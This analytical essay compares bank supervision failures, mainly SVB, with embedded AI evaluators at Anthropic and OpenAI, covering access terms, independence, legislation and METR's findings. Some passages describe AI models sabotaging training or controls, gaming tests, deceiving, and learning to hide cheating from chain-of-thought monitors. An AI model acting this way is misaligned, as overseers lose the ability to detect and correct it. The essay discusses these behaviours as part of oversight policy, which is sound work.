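SVB's depositors were mainly technology start-ups and their investors. The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion in a few years. When interest rates rose in 2022, its long-dated bonds lost value while customers were withdrawing their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a plan to restructure its balance sheet. A run followed, and the bank failed on 10 March. The FDIC expected the failure to cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion, according to *More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed*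 (GAO, 2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The San Francisco Fed supervised SVB together with California's state regulator. The Federal Reserve published a review of that supervision in April 2023. Examiners treated SVB as a regional bank until February 2021. Once it passed $100 billion in assets, it moved to the programme for large banks, which brought stricter rules and a dedicated team. That team had 15 full-time members by the end of 2022.

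The table shows what examiners told the bank and how they rated it. They left its other four component ratings at 2 throughout.

| Date | Management | Liquidity | Composite | What examiners told the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Its risk management fell well short of official guidance |
| April 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Its independent risk managers lacked authority, tools and resources |
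| May 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Its managers sometimes reacted to risks instead of anticipating them |
| November 2021 | – | – | – | Its plans and stress tests for a loss of deposits were inadequate (six findings) |
| May 2022 | – | – | – | Its board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective (three urgent findings) |
| August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Its weak governance now justified a downgrade |
| November 2022 | – | – | – | Its model of interest-rate risk was unreliable |

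Examiners had criticized the bank's management in writing for more than three years before they lowered the management rating. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a part of the Federal Reserve's review (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), explains that they waited because the bank was earning good profits and its weak controls had not yet led to losses. The reviewers call this perspective backward-looking and think the examiners could have justified a rating of 3 in May 2021.

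The large-bank team considered a downgrade within months of taking over. In November 2021 the team and officials in Washington decided that it needed more evidence, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only that May. It carried out another examination first, so the downgrade came nine and a half months after the findings on liquidity.

The next step was a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which the bank would commit to fixing its problems. Several offices had to agree on the text, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. They were still drafting it when the bank failed almost seven months later. The bank then had 31 open supervisory findings.

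Staff told the reviewers that their leaders had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticizing a bank, though no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Michael Barr, who became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in 2022, led the review, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the blame it places on the period before he arrived.

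### What the examiners did not see

Examiners gave SVB the best possible liquidity rating until 2021 because it owned many bonds that it could supposedly sell. They paid less attention to its depositors, who were mostly uninsured and similar enough to leave all at once. Because the rating was good, they then kept their reviews light. In the regional programme, one examiner might cover liquidity, interest rates and investments in two or three weeks. When specialists examined liquidity in late 2021, they found serious weaknesses in every area they reviewed.

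The same thing happened with interest rates. SVB exceeded its own limit on how much a rise in rates could reduce its long-term value for most of the time from September 2020. Examiners noticed this in three successive annual examinations but never made it a formal finding. Because they rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk satisfactory, a thorough examination did not seem urgent, and in 2022 the team postponed one until the third quarter of 2023. Inspectors in Gujarat did well by visiting the plants they suspected most. SVB's examiners also followed their suspicions, but they based them on earlier ratings that nobody had checked properly.

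SVB's managers also made the risks look smaller by changing their models. In April 2022 they assumed that deposits would stay longer, which made the bank look less exposed to rising rates. That August, the bank's own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October the managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the estimated need by about $13 billion. The examiners knew about these changes and planned to review in 2023 whether they were reasonable.

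In December 2022 the supervisory team did warn senior officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss. But the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of the review, reports that in January 2023 officials thought the liquidity rating might go either up or down. They planned to lower the market risk rating to 3, but the bank failed before they sent the letter.

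### Too little power or too little will

Investigators disagree about why nobody forced SVB to act sooner. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a criticism to an enforcement action were often unclear. GAO (2024) later added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable rule on corporate governance and risk management, which may also have delayed stronger action.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that supervisors had failed to enforce existing rules, and that their demands weren't aimed at the risks that made the bank fail. The Federal Reserve's review supports much of this. SVB was apparently breaking a rule on how much cash and easily sold assets it had to hold. It also went most of 2022 without the chief risk officer that another rule required, but supervisors chose not to cite the violation because the bank was trying to fill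 the post. Of the 31 open findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, 6 concerned liquidity and only 1 concerned interest rates. That mix resembles Tarullo's complaint about checklists, although a cyberattack can also ruin a bank.

A shortage of staff explains some of the earlier failures. The hours examiners spent on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019 while the bank was growing quickly, and the Federal Reserve's inspector general (OIG, 2023) concluded that the regional approach had not evolved with the bank. Hours increased sharply after 2021, but the delays continued.

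The officials in Washington who oversaw the supervisors did not warn of trouble either. In 2022 they rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the ability of its SVB team. They had helped decide SVB's ratings, so they were partly assessing their own work.

Secrecy caused a further problem because SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. Senior officials considered removing him after they discussed the downgrade, but ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that they decided against it because his removal would have revealed confidential information about the bank.

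### How examiners treated other exposed banks in 2022

SVB might have been an exception. In *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Granja and Gopalan (2025) used confidential ratings from about 7,000 examinations to find out how examiners treated other banks with similar exposures. Examinations follow a schedule, and the banks examined before and after rates began to rise had about the same exposure to interest rates.

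Before the second quarter of 2022, examiners were no more likely to downgrade banks with large interest-rate exposures than other banks. They began to respond only after rates had started to rise and bond prices had fallen. Duration measures how sensitive a bank's investments are to interest rates. From then on, each extra year of duration raised the chance of a liquidity downgrade by 0.6 percentage points. A bank one standard deviation more exposed than average was therefore about 3 percentage points more likely to receive one.

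Examiners never treated banks more harshly for having many uninsured deposits, although those deposits made SVB fail so fast. Their response to losses on bonds depended on how the bank classed the bonds. A bank must show any loss of value on its balance sheet if it classes a bond as available for sale, but only in a footnote if it declares that it will hold the bond to maturity. Examiners started to downgrade banks for losses on available-for-sale bonds in the second quarter of 2022, but did not do so for losses on held-to-maturity bonds until after SVB collapsed.

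Those footnotes were public, so better access to the banks would not have helped here. Examiners had some reason to discount the losses, since a bond held to maturity normally pays back in full, but a bank can hold its bonds that long only if enough depositors leave their money in the bank.

After a downgrade, banks cut their share of long-term securities by only about 1 percentage point on average, from a typical 21.5%. By then, a bank could reduce its exposure quickly only by selling bonds at a loss, which may be why so few did. Granja and Gopalan estimate that earlier downgrades would have averted losses equal to about 1% of the affected banks' core capital. They call this estimate back-of-the-envelope, and they could follow banks for only a few quarters. Some banks may also have acted before the downgrade, so the true effect of supervision may be larger.

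Federal examiners were clearly stricter than state examiners in the study of rotating examinations, but Granja and Gopalan found no significant differences between the agencies. The slow response in 2022 therefore doesn't seem to have been the fault of one lenient agency. Examiners' attention to interest-rate risk had also risen and fallen with interest rates around the increases of the late 1980s and mid-1990s.

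### Deference at the largest banks

SVB's dedicated team was new, but resident examiners had worked at the large banks at the centre of the 2008 crisis for years. After the crisis, the New York Fed commissioned David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to review its work. Beim and Christopher McCurdy completed a draft in August 2009.

Supervisors were too deferential to banks, particularly in profitable periods, according to the Federal Reserve's later summary of the findings. They concentrated more on recognizing risks than on acting on them. Their preference for consensus delayed decisions and smoothed over complex issues. They had also moved from reviewing risks to reviewing banks' procedures for managing them.

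Beim and McCurdy also criticized supervisors for comparing banks with one another instead of judging each by an absolute standard. If every large bank makes the same dangerous loans, the most careful of them will look safe. An evaluator who decides that an AI developer is safe because its rivals are worse would make the same mistake.

The Federal Reserve never formally completed the Beim report or a similar internal report from 2010, and it circulated both mainly among its own staff. The reports still influenced how it reorganized supervision of the very largest banks. SVB was not in that group, and the people who reviewed its failure in 2023 found many of the same faults.

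### Whether examiners should work inside the bank

In 2013 the OCC asked supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, whose big banks had survived the crisis well, to review how it oversaw large and midsize banks. Jonathan Fiechter, a former official of the OCC and the International Monetary Fund, led the group. Its report (OCC, 2013) recommended moving most resident examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices.

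The reasons for moving examiners to a shared office had as much to do with isolation as with loyalty. Examiners based at one bank talked less to colleagues at other banks. Some had stayed at the same bank for many years and might have become stale or too familiar with its middle managers. With little experience of other banks, they might also assume that its controls were adequate. Fiechter told American Banker that a shared office would keep examiners from becoming too isolated and help them treat banks consistently. The banks liked the frequent contact with resident examiners but wanted to hear more about how other banks managed risk.

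The reviewers accepted that working inside a bank makes it easier to reach its managers and use its information systems, and they wanted to keep a resident programme, though a much smaller one. The OCC (2014) partly agreed. It promised to reduce the number of examiners on site over time and, in cities with more than one large bank, to move large-bank examiners to a different one every five years. It also planned to expand a central group of specialists, who could compare practices across banks, from 21 people to 100. The number of examiners assigned to each bank would not fall, and those who stayed on site would keep unrestricted access to the bank's data.

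This advice deserves some weight because it came from experienced supervisors, but they did not test it. They spent about a week at the OCC and did not compare the results of resident and non-resident examiners. Canadian and Australian banks may have survived the crisis for reasons unrelated to where their examiners worked. A review team returned in 2016 and judged that the OCC had become more effective (OCC, 2016), but three of the team's five members were assessing changes they had proposed.

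Studies suggest that American banks take more risk when their supervisors are farther away. That doesn't contradict the reviewers, because examiners in an office across town keep most of the advantage of being close. The reviewers' argument favours rotating examiners and bringing them together, but gives no reason to visit banks less. An evaluator who has seen only one AI developer would also struggle to tell whether its safeguards were unusually good or bad.

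The reviewers made another observation relevant to SVB. Some OCC examiners hesitated to lower a bank's rating from 2 to 3 because the downgrade would trigger legal penalties they considered excessive in that case. Examiners called such a bank a "dirty 2". In the deterrence formula, a heavier automatic sanction raises *S* but may lower *a*, because examiners become reluctant to trigger it. In the reviewers' own countries, supervisors chose a response to suit each case.

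GAO recommended almost the opposite in 2011, when it asked regulators to consider adding triggers other than capital to the rules that force them to act on weak banks. The two recommendations conflict less if the new triggers are facts such as rapid growth or heavy reliance on a few depositors, because examiners could not avoid those triggers by withholding a downgrade.

### The cases that nobody writes up

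Post-mortems are a biased sample because investigators write them only about failures. Suppose examiners find a serious weakness at 100 banks, 95 fix it after a confidential warning, and 5 delay and fail. Investigators will report five cases in which examiners saw the problem and did too little. They cannot tell from those cases that the same kind of warning worked at the other 95 banks. Hirtle and Kovner note that most supervisory actions and their outcomes are confidential, so outsiders rarely hear about the successes.

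The bias affects even large collections of failures. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general examined 35 failures of state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve supervised. In many of them, examiners had identified the key risks but had not acted firmly enough in time. The pattern is consistent with SVB, but without a similar review of banks that survived, we can't tell whether examiners were slower at the banks that failed.

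Hindsight also makes the right decision look easier than it was. Investigators know that deposits and interest rates brought down SVB, but its examiners had to choose among dozens of possible problems. A supervisor who treated every such combination of weaknesses as an emergency would restrict many banks that were never going to fail.

Granja and Gopalan avoid most of this bias because they studied examinations of banks in general, including the many that survived. Their results make it more likely that the delays at SVB were part of a common pattern. The studies of natural experiments are still a better guide to how much supervision helps on average, and post-mortems are mainly useful for learning how it fails.

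### Which explanations fit

These cases support the theory of forbearance more than the theory of capture. At SVB, examiners had written down the weaknesses in management and liquidity planning long before anyone acted on them, as forbearance predicts. The evidence is weaker for Edward Kane's suggestion that officials delay to protect their own careers. SVB's supervisors mostly worried about whether they had enough proof and whether their superiors would back them, which is closer to what supervisors told Tarullo.

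The evidence for capture is mixed. SVB's large-bank team quickly found problems that its predecessors had let pass, as one would expect if the earlier examiners had grown too comfortable with the bank. But the new team was also larger and more specialized, and it applied stricter standards, so familiarity may not have been the cause. The deference that Beim and McCurdy described is better evidence of a shared outlook, though supervisors may defer to a profitable bank because its profits make it hard to criticize.

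False reassurance, unlike forbearance, explains why supervisors underestimated SVB's exposure to interest rates and nervous depositors. A good rating led to lighter reviews, which gave examiners little reason to change the rating. This cycle began to break when specialists who had not given the original rating examined SVB's liquidity from scratch, but nobody did the same for interest rates before the bank failed.

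## Terms on which evaluators work inside AI developers

SVB's examiners had a legal right to see the bank's records and, if their superiors agreed, could force it to change. Evaluators inside AI developers have only the rights each developer grants them by agreement. These agreements differ in how much evaluators can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

### METR at Anthropic

The six METR employees at Anthropic have about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. Amodei promised ongoing access, so it isn't tied to a single model or report. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's Claude models without a company veto.

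Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this right covered any non-public information, according to METR. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning themselves.

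METR's access seems to have grown more than its freedom to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and must be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. Bank examiners partly avoid this problem because they share one rating scale, though they still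 disagree about how to apply it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own assignment.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether the company's models try to undermine their own training, the training of their successors, or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, saved copies from different points in training, training data, monitoring records and access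 to some researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides have agreed on. They have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

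Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a score. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read these models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

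Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It plans to publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but a company that might one day be sold to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with that client.

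The table compares three of the arrangements with a resident bank examiner's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | Not announced | A team (SVB's dedicated team had 15) |
| Duration | Ongoing | 4 months | 6 weeks | Permanent, though individuals may rotate |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data, records and researchers | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | The bank's records, systems and staff |
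| Scope | Broad, on terms Anthropic offered | Four questions agreed with OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI, which rules on requests for more | Set by the supervisor |
| Pay | No cash, but free use of models | – | None, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Salary from the agency |
| Conflict rules | No shares in Anthropic and no dependence on it | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods | The same, and OpenAI must approve each person | A senior examiner must wait a year before joining the bank |
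| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | The same, and no results on internal-only models | Examiners keep most findings secret |
| Power to compel changes | None | None | None, but can appeal to a board committee | Orders, fines and limits on growth |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, even if its most alarming evidence comes from one. This is a serious limit, given Apollo Research's warning about the risks of internal use.

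However, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings, including evidence the public can't see, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

The agreements reflect different ideas of what evaluators are for. Apollo Research wants them to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer, and its four questions at OpenAI follow that plan. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks most such claims are still too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the risks and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. A list of claims shows clearly whether the developer has passed, but examiners can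 spend their time on listed items while the real danger is elsewhere, as SVB shows.

### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo Research cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

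This rule can reasonably be defended, because the engineer might be mistaken or might have been talking about a test system, and checking would prevent a false report. But asking for confirmation also tells OpenAI what somebody has been saying, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who. The rule works best for facts that leave a written record and worst for the sort of information examiners rely on when they rate a bank's management, such as whether senior staff ignored a warning.

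OpenAI also controls who talks to the evaluators. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for turning what they hear informally into official statements. That may be enough for technical questions, but an employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it if OpenAI must be told first.

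### Whether METR can check Anthropic

The newsletter writer SE Gyges objected to the comparison with bank examiners soon after Amodei made it, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts tokens, the units in which the companies sell the use of their models. Gyges points out that these tokens are worth a lot of money. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

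METR also has an indirect financial link to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient. However, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof. The link matters less if METR has plenty of other funders, and METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

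METR's own experience is better evidence for the objection than the funding is. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected some of its judgment calls and some disputes over redactions. One would expect an overseer that needs an invitation to face this pressure, however honest its staff are. Still, METR has criticized its host in public, concluding in November that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

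Cotra offers another answer to the worry about independence. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can judge whether the work was rigorous, and a company gains less from choosing a friendly evaluator. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust them to get every difficult judgment right. The redactions weaken this answer, because outsiders can't easily tell a careful conclusion from one that is generous to the company when the most informative evidence is secret.

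A simpler remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors. METR refuses cash, but this removes only part of the problem because Anthropic still chose METR. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would at least let readers judge how serious they are.

Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Bank examiners are also heavily outnumbered and work by sampling, so the ratio alone is weak evidence that METR has too few people. But METR now has to divide its staff among Anthropic, OpenAI and its other research. The $71 million should help it hire, if it can find enough people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a developer.

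The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't expel its examiners. Expelling METR would be embarrassing, particularly after Amodei's public commitment, so the evaluators have some protection. It would be less embarrassing for a developer to restrict access gradually, by leaving the evaluators out of a meeting or taking longer to answer requests. Transluce's plan to publish every refusal would make these restrictions harder to hide, and could be a useful term in other agreements.

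### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access, matching Anthropic's commitment. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. None has access to the company's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees show evaluators what they have missed. An evaluator who sees only selected documents can check their accuracy but may never learn that a more important document exists.

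Apollo Research set a similar standard in September, when it argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It then accepted a pilot with what it calls "scoped rules of access". Some access may well be better than none, and Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits on its access publicly. But an evaluator that accepts weak terms also lets the developer say it has outside evaluators on site, which could reassure people more than it should.

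In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but says Altman's own pledge went much further. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot because the four organizations are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

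The agreements don't deliver what Altman promised in September, but they may yet lead to it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

A short pilot is also better suited to advice than to deterrence. A flaw that Transluce finds in a test should stay fixed after its staff leave, but any deterrent effect could end with the pilot because OpenAI will know that nobody is watching.

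### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a month before it announced the pilot. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

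Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something the company was entitled to protect, such as a customer's data or an unrelated trade secret.

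The effect of the dismissals on other employees depends more on what they believe the reason was than on the true reason. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff think that talking to METR can get them fired, they will probably say less, even to evaluators whom OpenAI has invited in.

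OpenAI's approved lists could help with this, because an employee on the list knows that talking is allowed. But they don't help employees who aren't listed, and one of those employees may be the person with bad news. Bank employees have stronger protection, because federal law forbids an insured bank to fire them for telling a federal banking agency about a possible violation of the law or gross mismanagement. A private evaluator can't offer that protection, but a developer could promise something similar in its agreement with evaluators. For example, it could agree not to punish anyone for answering their questions in good faith, and to let staff speak to them without telling a manager.

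### Proposals and laws that would add legal force

No arrangement so far obliges the developer to act on what evaluators find, but a law could.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators time to examine the stronger model first.

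The plan is only a proposal. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". His suspicion is plausible, since rules written by the leading companies could suit them better than their rivals. But making evaluators mandatory would resolve one of Gyges's main complaints, that Anthropic is free to end its arrangement with METR. Anthropic aims to produce a separate proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

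The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would come closest to resident bank examination. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers more reason to heed a warning, but it would deter them less if the possible damage exceeded what the company could pay.

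As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Two other federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this makes strong legislation much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

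Government evaluators would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts as METR and the developers do. They might also hesitate to use their powers, as SVB's supervisors did. A law could reduce the risk of hesitation by requiring a response to specified findings, such as a model escaping its controls, instead of leaving every decision to an official's discretion.

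Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so the audit requirement should survive if one of them passes.

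An annual audit can miss models that a developer trains and uses between visits, but the developer can't cancel the audit, whereas it could cancel any of the embedded arrangements. Illinois's audits could still fail as Gujarat's did if developers can choose a lenient auditor and nobody repeats a sample of the tests.

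## What embedded assessments have found and whether companies changed course

Because embedded evaluators can't give orders, any influence so far must have come from persuasion or publicity. Nearly all the evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic, because Apollo Research and Transluce have only just started at OpenAI. There are too few assessments for statistics, but we can treat each one as a case study and ask what the evaluators learned, what the company then did and whether risk fell.

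### A wrong answer about training

A year before it had a team inside Anthropic, METR reviewed a pilot report in which the company argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means acting against people's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research or the training data of successor models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team read an unredacted draft and questioned Anthropic's staff in writing, in calls and in a shared chat channel.

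One of Anthropic's main arguments was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people who read its chain of thought would notice if it planned something harmful. The argument is weaker if training has penalized the model for what it writes in its chain of thought. A model penalized for writing that it is going to cheat on a test may learn to stop cheating, or it may only learn to stop mentioning it, and a reader can't easily tell which.

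METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that there had been no such pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that this might not be true. It then revised parts of the report and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

The wrong answer looks like an internal miscommunication, in which the people who filled in the checklist didn't know everything that had happened in training. Anthropic learned something about its own model from an outsider's follow-up question. Bank examiners do something similar when they check a sample of loan files instead of accepting a manager's summary. But METR wasn't embedded at Anthropic, so this is evidence for detailed outside review in general rather than for embedding.

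METR had more trouble checking the answers it received. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A team on site for months should find it easier to interview employees and verify such estimates.

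An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original issues were gone. Anthropic evidently took the criticism seriously.

The revisions did little to change the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR agreed was low. More promisingly, METR advised Anthropic to avoid putting unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and the company suggested steps in that direction for future models. If it followed through, those models should be easier to monitor.

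### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous partly because more capable models may arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Anthropic discussed this danger in a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions in Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its models, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR noted in an updated review that much of the report's other evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

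METR then studied the question from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced its embedded team in mid-October, so the assessment only partly tests the new arrangement.

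METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. If the score rose by *g*₀ points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and by *g*₁ points a year afterwards, then

acceleration = *g*₁ / *g*₀

An acceleration of 2 means that a year now brings as much progress as two years did before. The result depends on which models and methods go into the calculation.

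| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores that include other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

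METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The estimate of roughly 2 applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. Lorica cautions that it may not hold for more complex work. This matters for research, which also involves deciding which problems are worth solving.

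Access to internal data changed the result. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could claim that progress had jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models, which an outside forecaster would not have had, make that claim hard to defend, and the latest scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

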